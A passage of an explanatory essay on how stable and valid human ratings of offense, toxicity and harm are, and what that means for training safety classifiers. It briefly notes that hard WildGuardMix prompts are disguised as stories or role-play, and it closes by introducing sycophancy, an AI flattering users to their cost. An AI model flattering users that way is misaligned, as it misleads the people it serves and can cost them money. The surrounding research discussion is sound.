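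The choice of measure could affect who gets an operation. The researchers simulated a rule that offered a knee replacement to people with both severe pain and severe arthritis. When they replaced the radiologists' grade with the network's score, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. No one in the study received surgery on that basis, so the study doesn't show whether these patients would benefit. The researchers also couldn't identify which features of the X-rays the network's score was based on, and they said other researchers needed to test the network on patients outside their dataset.

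### Three explanations for a gap

When a person's report disagrees with another measurement, the report may be wrong, the instrument may be wrong, or the two may measure different things. The disagreement alone doesn't show which. Doctors who saw mild damage on an X-ray and a high pain score could have blamed the patient's report, the grading system or the patient's stressful job, and all three would have fitted the data.

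A report is wrong if the person didn't feel what they described, or if they blamed the wrong cause. SAMSON tested for the second kind of error by changing the suspected cause without telling participants. Testing for the first is harder, but a researcher could ask people about their pain both in private and in front of a doctor who controls access to painkillers, in random order. If people report more pain in front of the doctor, some of those reports are probably exaggerated.

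If the instrument is wrong, a better one should bring the measurements closer together, as happened with the knees. If Black patients had only used the pain scale differently, we would not expect a network trained without any Black patients' X-rays to narrow the gap. The remaining gap, a little over half of the original, could still reflect scale use, stress or damage that X-rays don't show.

If measurements of injury and pain are both accurate but concern different things, improving either one won't make them agree. A disc can be degenerated without hurting. To find out whether it is the source of someone's pain, doctors need to change something and see whether the pain changes too. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A doctor can inject fluid into the disc to see whether it reproduces the patient's usual pain, or numb a suspected source to see whether the pain goes away.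 In one study of 40 patients, the injection and a nerve block agreed in only 46.5% of cases. Both tests also rely on the patient to say whether it hurts.

The most informative study would combine these approaches. It would measure the same people repeatedly with both the report and the instrument, randomly change the suspected cause without revealing the change, and record a later outcome that neither measurement determines. For the knees, researchers could randomly assign patients with a mild grade but a severe network score to real or sham surgery. If the real surgery relieved much more pain and helped patients walk further, the network had probably found damage that the radiologists missed.

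Hostile comments are harder to study this way than statins, because a researcher can't hide an insult from someone who has to read it. Readers' expectations are easier to vary. A newspaper could show the same comment to two randomly chosen groups of readers and warn only one group that it may be upsetting. If the warned group rates its discomfort at 6 and the other group at 3, the warning accounts for half of the warned group's rating. Those readers may really feel worse, but a classifier trained on their ratings would attribute all of their discomfort to the comment.

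## How stable are ratings of offensive and harmful content?

People can rate the same comment differently if they are given a warning, or if the day, question or screen changes. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that in one widely used dataset, some retweets of the same tweet have different labels. A classifier that reads only the text can't match both labels.

### The same person, two weeks later

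In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label 50 texts as offensive or not, then asked them again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds repeated their answer 74.4% of the time. Two different people gave the same answer 68.3% of the time.

Suppose each annotator has a settled view of each text but sometimes labels it differently by mistake. Their two labels disagree only if they make a mistake in exactly one of the two rounds, so if the chance of a mistake is $e$, then $2e(1-e) = 0.256$ and $e$ is about 0.15. About 15% of the labels would then differ from the annotator's settled view.

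Earlier annotators had disagreed about these texts, so ordinary comments would probably get more consistent labels. Sixteen people is also a small group. But an earlier hate-speech study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found almost the same rate, 74.5%, over a similar interval. Offense is also not unusually hard to judge consistently. People repeated their answers 72.6% of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another, which sounds more like a matter of fact.

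Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeat ratings would also show why annotators disagree. If annotators repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, the text probably divides opinion. If they change their own answers, the text is probably ambiguous or they weren't paying attention. The first test didn't support this. Two language researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and their categories did not predict how stable the labels were. The sorting may have been at fault, since the two researchers barely agreed with each other.

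Few researchers collect repeat ratings. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language and computing and found 56 that reported them, only one of which was about abusive language. Many of the 56 repeated items in the same session, when people may remember their earlier answers. Little seems to have changed since. Very few of the people interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had measured whether annotators agree with themselves, and *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of hateful and offensive labels, lists the lack of this measurement among its limitations. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes a check, though for a milder task. Annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, and on 24 repeats they gave the same rating 16 to 19 times, depending on the kind of similarity.

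### How well could a perfect classifier score?

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a classifier can reach. That is slightly too pessimistic. Suppose two annotators disagree on a share $D$ of comments, and a developer scores a classifier against one annotator's labels. The classifier does best by giving each comment the answer that most annotators would give. Its accuracy then lies between

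$$1 - D \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 2D}}{2}$$

The lower figure applies if all the disagreement comes from comments that split annotators evenly, because the classifier can do no better than chance on those. The higher figure applies if annotators make errors equally often on every comment, because the classifier can avoid those errors. For one person's labels in the two-week study, $D$ is 0.256, so even a classifier built to imitate that person could match only 74% to 85% of them.

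Published agreement figures usually correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha does this, as does Cohen's kappa for two annotators. If half the items are harmful, an alpha or kappa of $\kappa$ puts the best accuracy between $(1+\kappa)/2$ and $(1+\sqrt{\kappa})/2$.

Several recent datasets provide figures for these formulas. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists sorted 20 posts into four levels of suicide risk. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), students labelled chatbot prompts as safe or harmful. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), students labelled toxicity after three rounds of training.

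| Ratings | Agreement | Highest correlation with one rater | Best accuracy against one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk in posts (*Beyond the Flag*) | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97–0.98 | — |
| Harmful prompts (Ferrao and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 78–87% |
| Chatbot replies (Jafari and colleagues) | 0.09–0.30 | 0.29–0.54 | — |
| Toxicity (*Something Just Like TRuST*) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 78–87% |
| Toxicity, three datasets from 2020 to 2022 | 0.46–0.64 | 0.68–0.80 | 73–90% |

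The figures in the accuracy column are for a yes-or-no choice with half the items harmful, so they don't apply to the psychiatrists' scales. A classifier with 95% accuracy on labels like the students' was probably tested on easier comments or has learned the annotators' errors.

Psychiatrists produced both the best and the worst agreement in the table, partly because judging how much danger a person is in is a different task from judging whether a chatbot answered them well. The measures also differ, and the kappa in *Beyond the Flag* gives little weight to disagreements between neighbouring levels, which were the only kind that occurred. Reliability also depends on how much the items vary. If most of the chatbot replies were fairly good, the same amount of rating error would produce a lower figure for them than for posts that ranged from no risk to an emergency.

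That can't explain everything, because some psychiatrists' ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a bad label could do the most damage. If the published figures describe single ratings, averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the correlation limits to only about 0.47 and 0.75.

High agreement is possible for toxicity too. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), two researchers independently gave 94% of comments the same label, with a kappa of 0.87, which would allow a classifier to reach 94% to 97% accuracy. But they were colleagues on the same project, and both knew the videos the comments were about. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), the reviewers discussed sentences they disagreed on and could change their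 ratings, and the final test set contains only sentences on which they all agreed. A classifier that does well on that set may still struggle with the excluded sentences.

Rare labels can also make agreement look worse than it is. In an example from *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), two annotators agree on 99 of 100 posts but have a kappa of 0, because one of them misses the only hate speech. Developers at least need to know the agreement figure, but *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found that 15 of the 54 datasets with human labels didn't report one.

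### Relabelling WildGuardMix

The students' prompts came from WildGuardMix, a public collection that developers use to train safety classifiers for chatbots. To find hard ones, Ferrao and colleagues trained three models on a tenth of the collection, applied them to the rest, and kept prompts whose average predicted chance of being harmful was between 35% and 65%. About 70% of these disguised what the user wanted, for example as a story or a role-playing game. Six students then labelled 1,275 prompts without seeing the original labels.

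Their verdict matched the original for 72.5% of the prompts. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

Ordinary disagreement among the students could account for most of the changed labels. Their kappa of 0.55 means that two students would agree on about 78% of the prompts if half were harmful, which is only about five percentage points higher than their agreement with the original labels. The changes therefore don't show that the students were right. They also don't mean that more than a quarter of WildGuardMix is wrong, since the easy prompts were left out.

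It probably doesn't account for all of them. The students moved 18.7% of the disguised prompts from safe to harmful, but only 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues think the disguises fooled automated labelling more than they fooled people. They also trained the same classifier on each set of labels. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed harms and false alarms, rose from 0.800 with the old labels to 0.811 with the new ones. The improvement is small, but it suggests the new labels were at least somewhat better.

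### Hateful, offensive or toxic?

"Hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" have different meanings, but developers often combine datasets as if they were interchangeable. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023) gave crowdworkers a separate definition for each term. A hateful comment expresses hatred of a group or aims to humiliate its members, and an offensive comment is hurtful, derogatory or obscene. The definition of "toxic" came from Perspective API and includes being likely to make readers want to leave the discussion. A comment that swears at a broken printer may therefore be offensive but not hateful, while a politely worded claim that a religious minority is subhuman is hateful even though it contains no obscenities.

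In *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations* (2023), Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues found that crowdworkers did not use "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" interchangeably. Features of the definitions and the annotators' own characteristics explained much of the difference in usage.

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, tested how much the choice of definition affects a classifier. They had crowdworkers relabel comments from existing datasets under five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, and a broad one covering any of these. Agreement was low and varied from batch to batch. It was steadiest for "toxic" and the broad definition, but still below 0.5. Even on comments from a hate-speech dataset, crowdworkers were more consistent when judging toxicity than when judging hate speech.

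The researchers then scored classifiers against the old and new labels. One classifier, which they had trained on hate speech from Twitter, was 79% accurate on a set of Facebook comments with their original labels. Against the new labels, the same classifier was 78% accurate for the broad definition, 75% for "toxic", 62% for "abusive", 58% for "hateful" and 56% for "offensive". Some of the drop may reflect the new crowdworkers' inconsistency rather than the wording.

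Using AI annotators doesn't remove the problem. According to *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), changing the definition of hate speech also affects how well language models classify it, and the effect differs by model.

### One screen or two

The layout of the task affects ratings even when the definitions are identical. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of the same job. In each version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

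| How annotators answered | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

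The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks. On a single screen, an annotator can tick "offensive" and move on without thinking much about hate speech, whereas a separate screen requires a second answer. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

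In a set of 10,000 similar tweets, moving from the first design in the table to the fourth would add about 670 hate-speech labels, even if nobody's opinion of hate speech changed.

The layouts also led to different labels on individual tweets. When Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from each pair of layouts, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. It is unclear how much of that disagreement came from the layout, because three new people using the same layout would have disagreed too, and the experiment didn't repeat any layout. Classifiers trained on the five sets of labels agreed with each other more than the labels did, with alphas between 0.75 and 0.84 for hate speech. Training seems to average out some of the noise, but it can't recover hate-speech labels that a layout consistently discouraged people from giving.

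### Tired and hardened annotators

Annotators report that their mood affects their labels. One annotator interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said that on days when they were fed up with how sensitive everyone is, they might label a doubtful tweet "non-hate speech". Another found hate-speech work so exhausting that they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes, but had no such trouble with other tasks. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), toxic content distressed annotators and reduced the time they were willing to work.

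Interviews can't show how far the labels drift. A tired annotator might click "not offensive" to finish sooner, and one who has read many slurs might stop noticing the mild ones. Distress could also make someone quicker to object. Kern and colleagues found that classifiers matched offensive-language labels from the second half of an annotator's job less well than those from the first, which may be a sign of fatigue. A direct test would be to show annotators the same comments at the beginning and end of a shift and randomise the order of the rest.

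### When clear cases become rare

Annotators may also change their standards because the mix of comments changes. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) studied this kind of shift with coloured dots. The researchers showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they gradually reduced the share of blue dots from half to 6% for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not to be. The students who kept seeing the same share of blue dots did not change their standard.

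The effect was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the researchers told students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for being consistent. It also appeared whether the change was sudden or gradual. When blue dots became more common, students grew less willing to call a dot blue.

Two further studies used judgments closer to harm. In one, people decided whether each of 800 computer-generated faces belonged to a threatening person. In the other, they decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry out each of 240 proposed scientific studies. As threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the neutral faces as threats, and as unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

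Suppose a newspaper's filter starts removing obvious insults before its moderators see them. If the moderators behave like the people in these studies, they will start marking remarks such as "Did you even read the article?" as toxic. The newspaper could then conclude that its comments are as nasty as ever and train a stricter filter on the new labels. Gilbert, one of the researchers, warned in a Harvard University news release that people whose job is to reduce something can't always tell when their work is done (republished by Medical Xpress, 2018). The same effect may be one cause of the widening that Haslam describes in the concepts of bullying and trauma, though Levari and colleagues took no position on whether such widening is good or bad.

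None of the seven studies tested content moderation. The one that used research proposals comes closest, because people had to read a text and apply an ethical standard, but moderators work from written rules and may see thousands of comments a week. Moderators might even err the other way and miss harmful comments when these become rare, since people in visual search tasks often miss targets that have become rare.

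The reverse effect could also matter for training data. Developers often collect extra toxic comments so that a classifier has enough examples. Annotators who read mostly slurs may not label milder insults as toxic, which would make their labels too lenient for an ordinary comment section, where the same insults would stand out.

### Guessing what will distress a reader

Trigger warnings tell readers that a text contains something they may find distressing, such as violence or racism. Writers usually attach them to a whole story. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024), Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues tried to identify the specific passages that call for a warning. They used keywords to select 4,135 five-sentence passages of fan fiction, and three annotators judged whether each needed one of eight warnings.

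Annotators were instructed to imagine a vulnerable reader. For the warning about death, they had to suppose that they had "suffered through death in the past" and wanted a warning before reading about it. The labels are therefore third-person ratings of expected distress.

Annotators did not agree much, even though they imagined the same reader. Alpha averaged 0.35 across the eight warnings, which would limit a classifier to between 68% and 80% accuracy against one annotator on a balanced test. Agreement was lowest for war (0.22) and highest for racism (0.52), though the racism figure might have been lower if the researchers had not replaced an annotator who systematically disagreed with the other two. Some annotators also wanted warnings far more often than others. One asked for a violence warning on 9% of passages, while the other two each asked for one on 25%.

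| Annotators who wanted a warning | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,234 | 54% |
| One | 935 | 23% |
| Two | 613 | 15% |
| All three | 353 | 9% |

The cases that annotators rated unanimously tended to contain heavy slurs or graphic descriptions. They disagreed about background mentions, such as a man in a wheelchair, and about settings far from ordinary life, such as a town of diseased mutants.

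On balanced tests, most classifiers averaged between 60% and 70% accuracy, and the best one for each warning usually reached 70% to 80%. Classifiers did worse on passages where people had disagreed. One type correctly classified 66% of passages with three votes for a warning, but only 44% of those with two. The tests used combined votes, which are steadier than one person's labels, so better classifiers could still improve on these scores.

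A fan-fiction site that added a warning whenever at least one of the three annotators wanted it would put warnings on 46% of these passages. The share would fall to 23% if the site required a majority and 9% if it required all three. More annotators could show which passages people generally expect to be distressing, but the site would have to ask bereaved readers to find out which ones actually distress them.

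## Are differences between annotators error or information?

Suppose one of the three fan-fiction annotators wants a warning on a funeral scene and the other two don't. She may have misread the scene, or her father may have died last month. One view is that each passage has a single correct label and annotators who choose another are mistaken, so a developer should collect more labels and average them. The other view is that the scene distresses some people and not others, so any single label will be wrong for somebody.

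In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran argue that differences between annotators are information. They point out that older methods try to recover the correct label by discounting unreliable annotators. They prefer to keep each annotator's answers, because a majority vote hides the opinions of people who are underrepresented among annotators. For example, older adults can see remarks about ageing differently from crowdworkers, who are mostly young.

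Both views fit the same equation for the rating $X_{ij}$ that annotator $j$ gives to comment $i$:

$$X_{ij} = \mu + c_i + a_j + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $c_i$ is how much worse people generally find this comment than the average comment, $a_j$ is how much higher this annotator rates everything than the average annotator does, $d_{ij}$ is the annotator's particular reaction to this comment, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. If each comment has one correct answer, only $\mu + c_i$ matters. If comments affect people differently, $d_{ij}$ matters too, and so may part of $a_j$, although $a_j$ also includes the annotator's habits in using the scale.

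Suppose a comment's average rating is 5. Dana usually rates comments 1 point higher than other people do, but she gives this one an 8. The 2 points beyond her usual difference could be a real reaction or a slip, and only repeat ratings can show which.

### One hundred people and 150 prompts

In most datasets, only a few people rate each comment, so it is hard to tell whether a severe rating reflects a harsh annotator or a nasty comment. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans all rate the same 150 chatbot prompts. Participants imagined that an AI assistant had given each prompt a helpful and accurate answer, and they rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, a request for help with trafficking children marked the top, and participants used their own values to rate prompts in between.

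To get borderline cases, the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from innocent to plainly harmful. A search program then picked 150 that covered many topics and came mostly from the middle of that range. One prompt that people disagreed about asked which objects academic studies mention most often in cases of self-harm.

Li and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in ratings they could explain. "Traits" in the table means ten facts such as age, education and politics, plus three scores from questionnaires on values, morals and empathy.

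| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Annotators' traits | 2.3% |
| Traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Prompt features and traits together | about 30% |

People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings, as did heavier users of social media. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

Among the prompt features, child harm, self-harm and crime went with higher ratings, while psychological harm went with lower ones. This doesn't mean people thought distress made a prompt safer, because the analysis compares prompts alike in their other features, and an AI model decided which prompts involved psychological harm. The estimate could change with different prompts, since the researchers fitted 42 features to only 150 prompts. But if the estimate holds, people who judge harm in general give distress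 less weight than physical danger, and their labels would be a poor substitute for reports from people in distress.

Li and colleagues explain the small size of the effect, 2.3%, by their choice of prompts, which ranged from harmless to harmful, so most of the variation was bound to come from the prompts. The percentage is also small because it describes single ratings, which contain a lot of random error. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points (a variance of 900). Traits would account for about 21 of that variance, or a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Two people whose traits put them one standard deviation above and below the average would differ by about 9 points on a typical prompt. Averaging more ratings reduces random error but not this gap. A panel of one type of person might rate a prompt 54 and a panel of the other type 45, so a developer who blocks everything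 above 50 would block the prompt only with the first panel.

Li and colleagues also tested whether AI models could learn individual differences. They had the language model GPT-4.1 predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts, using ratings of the other 100 as examples. When the examples were everyone's average ratings, the average error was 25.4 points, hardly better than the 26.3 with no examples. The error fell to 19.6 when the examples were the person's own ratings.

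That improvement shows that people differ consistently, because random errors on one set of prompts wouldn't help predict ratings of another. It doesn't show that they have different values, because a model can also improve its predictions by quickly learning that someone adds 15 points to everything. When GPT-4.1 summarized each person's values from their ratings and predicted from the summary, the error was 23.3, so less than half of the improvement remained. Li and colleagues conclude that such summaries miss some of what drives people's judgments. Part of what the summaries miss may be how each person uses the scale.

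### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The PluriHarms ratings are third-person, since annotators did not have to say how a prompt affected them. Annotators need only know how they feel to give a first-person rating, but a third-person rating also depends on whom they imagine and how well they understand those people.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected both kinds of rating for a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. Where possible, they chose images on which trained safety raters had disagreed. Participants answered "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" on a five-point scale.

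*Just a Strange Pic*, a companion study by Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), reports the average answers on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

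Every group expected other people to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. If they were thinking of people like the other participants, they overestimated the harm by about 0.3 points on average. But the question didn't specify who the others were, and some raters had more vulnerable people in mind. One wrote that an image could be traumatic for women who had experienced sexual harassment at work.

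The groups differed more when rating harm to themselves than when rating harm to others. Rastogi and colleagues estimated a 57% chance that a Black rater would report more harm to self than a White rater would, where 50% would mean no difference. For harm to others, the chance was 53%. When they compared women with men, the chance that a woman would report more harm was 55% for harm to self and 52% for harm to others. A developer who asked only about harm to others would therefore underestimate how differently the images affected people.

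Wang and colleagues tested whether women and non-White raters were reacting to pictures of people like themselves. After they removed 350 sexual or gender-related images from the gender comparison, the difference between harm to self and harm to others was still smaller for women than for men, by 0.14 points instead of 0.155. Removing 200 images about race or nationality from the ethnicity comparison barely changed that result either. Differences in how people use the scale are also an unlikely explanation, because subtracting one of a person's answers from the other removes any fixed habit of giving high numbers.

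Raters' written comments suggest that they didn't treat all discomfort as harm. They mentioned fear 233 times, nearly half of them about violent images. The next largest share concerned images that raters had not classed as harmful. For example, badly drawn faces frightened some people.

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) used 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos to test how well people can guess what offends others. They aimed for 20 annotators per comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. Annotators rated how offensive they found each comment and how offensive they thought people of other political affiliations would find it. The researchers call the second rating "vicarious offense".

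| Comparison | Agreement (kappa), general comments | Agreement (kappa), comments mentioning abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' own ratings and Republicans' guesses about them | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Democrats' own ratings and independents' guesses about them | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Republicans' and independents' guesses about Democrats | 0.44 | 0.57 |

On abortion, Republicans and independents agreed fairly well about what would offend Democrats, but their guesses matched Democrats' own ratings no better than chance. A developer who hired only Republicans and independents to label what offends Democrats would get useless labels that looked fairly reliable because the annotators agreed.

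The abortion figures may exaggerate how little people understand each other. On comments about guns, nearly every comparison was close to zero, including those between people's own ratings. If the Democrats who rated a comment didn't agree among themselves, there was no shared opinion for anyone to guess. The general comments are probably a better guide, and people's guesses on those were mediocre but not worthless.

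Finding a comment offensive also didn't usually mean wanting it removed. Of the general comments that their own group found offensive, Democrats and Republicans each thought only 23% should be barred from social media.

### Asking the people a comment targets

Ordinary labelling often leaves out the people a comment is about. Suppose 10% of annotators belong to the group a slur targets, and a developer assigns five annotators at random to each comment. There is a 59% chance that none of the five belongs to the group, and less than a 1% chance that group members form a majority.

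*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that developers should find out separately what the group a text targets thinks of it, because members of that group would be most affected and are more likely to have relevant experience. The researchers built a system that predicts which group a text targets, then predicts how annotators from that group would rate it, using their demographic details and their answers to questions such as whether toxic posts are a problem. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of the target group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a standard model.

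Members of target groups rate texts differently from other annotators, in ways a model can partly predict. This doesn't show that their ratings identify harm more accurately, because the only test of the model was whether its predictions matched those ratings. The model also has to identify the groups a text is about, and in a check of 100 examples it got them exactly right only 58% of the time.

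Differences between groups can be small. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and they did not differ clearly from those of the African American pool. The gap between the control and African American pools was larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times the African American pool's. But African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult.

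Averages over thousands of comments can hide disagreement about particular ones. On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. Of the comments with these large differences, 71% mentioned one of the identities in the study, compared with about half of the comments with no difference.

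Some of the disagreement between groups is probably random error. Two pools of five similar people would also disagree sometimes, and comments about identity may be harder for everyone to judge. Recruiting a second pool from each group would show how much of the disagreement is random.

Giving targeted groups more weight wouldn't necessarily mean hiding more comments. Where the African American and control pools disagreed most, the control pool judged 7.2% of the comments toxic and the African American pool 4.5%.

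### Misreading a dialect

Researchers have studied outsiders' false alarms most closely in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent rules. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Sap and colleagues (2019) found models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets, and all five labeled tweets in the dialect abusive more often than other tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false alarm rate as high as 46%.

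In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. The tweet's words were the same either way, so the experiment is better evidence of bias than a higher rate of offensive labels for one dialect, which might be due to differences in the tweets' content.

Beliefs matter as well as unfamiliarity. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to miss toxicity in anti-Black language, but were more likely than others to call African American English toxic. For anti-Black language, Perspective API's scores were closer to these annotators' ratings than to the ratings of annotators with weaker racist beliefs. Changing the toxicity threshold wouldn't correct labels like these, because a higher threshold would hide fewer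 harmless tweets in the dialect but let through more anti-Black abuse.

Language models that replace human annotators have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, and 18 of them rated texts in the dialect as more toxic than texts in standard American English. Toxicity ratings differed by an average of only 0.09 on the study's scale, but ratings of how professional the writer sounded differed by 0.77.

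For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), African American annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) labelled the emotions in tweets that used it heavily. Judged against such labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, mislabelled 60% of the non-angry AAVE tweets as angry, compared with 25% for General American English.

A person who finds one of these tweets menacing may be sincerely uneasy, so their rating would accurately report their discomfort. But a classifier trained on such ratings would treat the dialect as a sign of harm.

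### Does a group have one view?

Members of a group don't all think alike, though giving extra weight to the group's ratings may seem to assume that they do. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A result of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. The result was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, the highest for any combination of age and ethnicity. Most other groups were close to 1, so a person's group is a weak guide to how they will rate an image.

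In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers which parts of their identity had shaped their judgments of two short texts. Two Black women disagreed about an advertisement for skin products. One thought it implied that non-white skin was inferior. The other said it made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her own skin. The first woman connected this objection to her ethnicity, but connected her objection to a job advertisement to her gender.

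A developer can give a group more weight without treating it as unanimous. If ten Black women read the advertisement and four object, the developer can record 0.4 for that group. Fleisig and colleagues built a system that predicts both the target group's average rating and how much its members will disagree. They suggest that texts which divide the group may need special care, and they warn that predicted ratings are no substitute for asking real members.

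Whom to ask depends on why group members' ratings get extra weight. If members understand a phrase better, a developer can test annotators on what it means, and an outsider who passes is as useful as a member. If the reason is that members are the ones affected, an outsider's knowledge isn't enough, though some members may never encounter such comments either. Neither reason settles what to do with a text that accuses one group of hurting another, since both groups could claim extra weight. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may struggle with such texts.

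### Telling bias from exposure

People in the PluriHarms study who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. Exposure may have taught them what such material leads to, or it may have made them overestimate its danger. Two checks would help a developer tell these explanations apart.

The first is whether the difference remains after readers are given more context. Suppose readers from a minority rate a comment 8 for harm and other readers rate it 3. Researchers could explain an unfamiliar phrase in the comment to a random half of each group. If the phrase is an old slur and the explanation raises the other readers' ratings to 7, those readers had lacked information. If it is a line from a song and the explanation lowers the minority readers' ratings to 4, they had misunderstood the comment.

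*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators a writer's dialect or race can reinforce their prejudices instead of suppressing them. This information might also make them reluctant to criticise a Black writer, which could explain part of the drop in ratings in Sap and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could test for this by telling another random group the writer's race without explaining the words. If that changes the ratings just as much, annotators are responding to the writer's race and not to a better understanding of the comment.

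The second check is whether the higher ratings predict later consequences. A newspaper could randomly vary which comments readers see first, then record over several months who stops posting, hides their identity or loses sleep. If ratings from readers with more exposure predict these outcomes better than other readers' ratings do, they contain information that averaging would lose. PluriHarms and DIVE can't supply this evidence because they recorded people's judgments but not what happened to them afterwards.

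| What happens when readers get context | Higher ratings predict consequences | Higher ratings don't predict consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The difference remains | Probably knowledge or greater vulnerability | Scale habits, brief discomfort or a harm that the study didn't measure |
| The lower ratings rise | The other readers had missed a harm | Both groups may be overestimating the harm |
| The higher ratings fall | A misunderstanding with real effects | A misunderstanding |

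Ratings based on prejudice can sometimes pass both checks. A reader who dislikes African American English might rate harmless comments as upsetting, keep the same ratings after someone explains what the comments mean, and then leave the website because of the comments. Her ratings would have predicted that she would leave, but the commenters would have done nothing wrong.

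## Do people notice when an AI system harms them?

The café owner who liked the chatbot's flattery and later lost her savings is invented. Most of the evidence on whether real people miss such harms comes from research on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. There is less evidence on the opposite mistake, objecting to something that does them good.

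### A million and a half conversations

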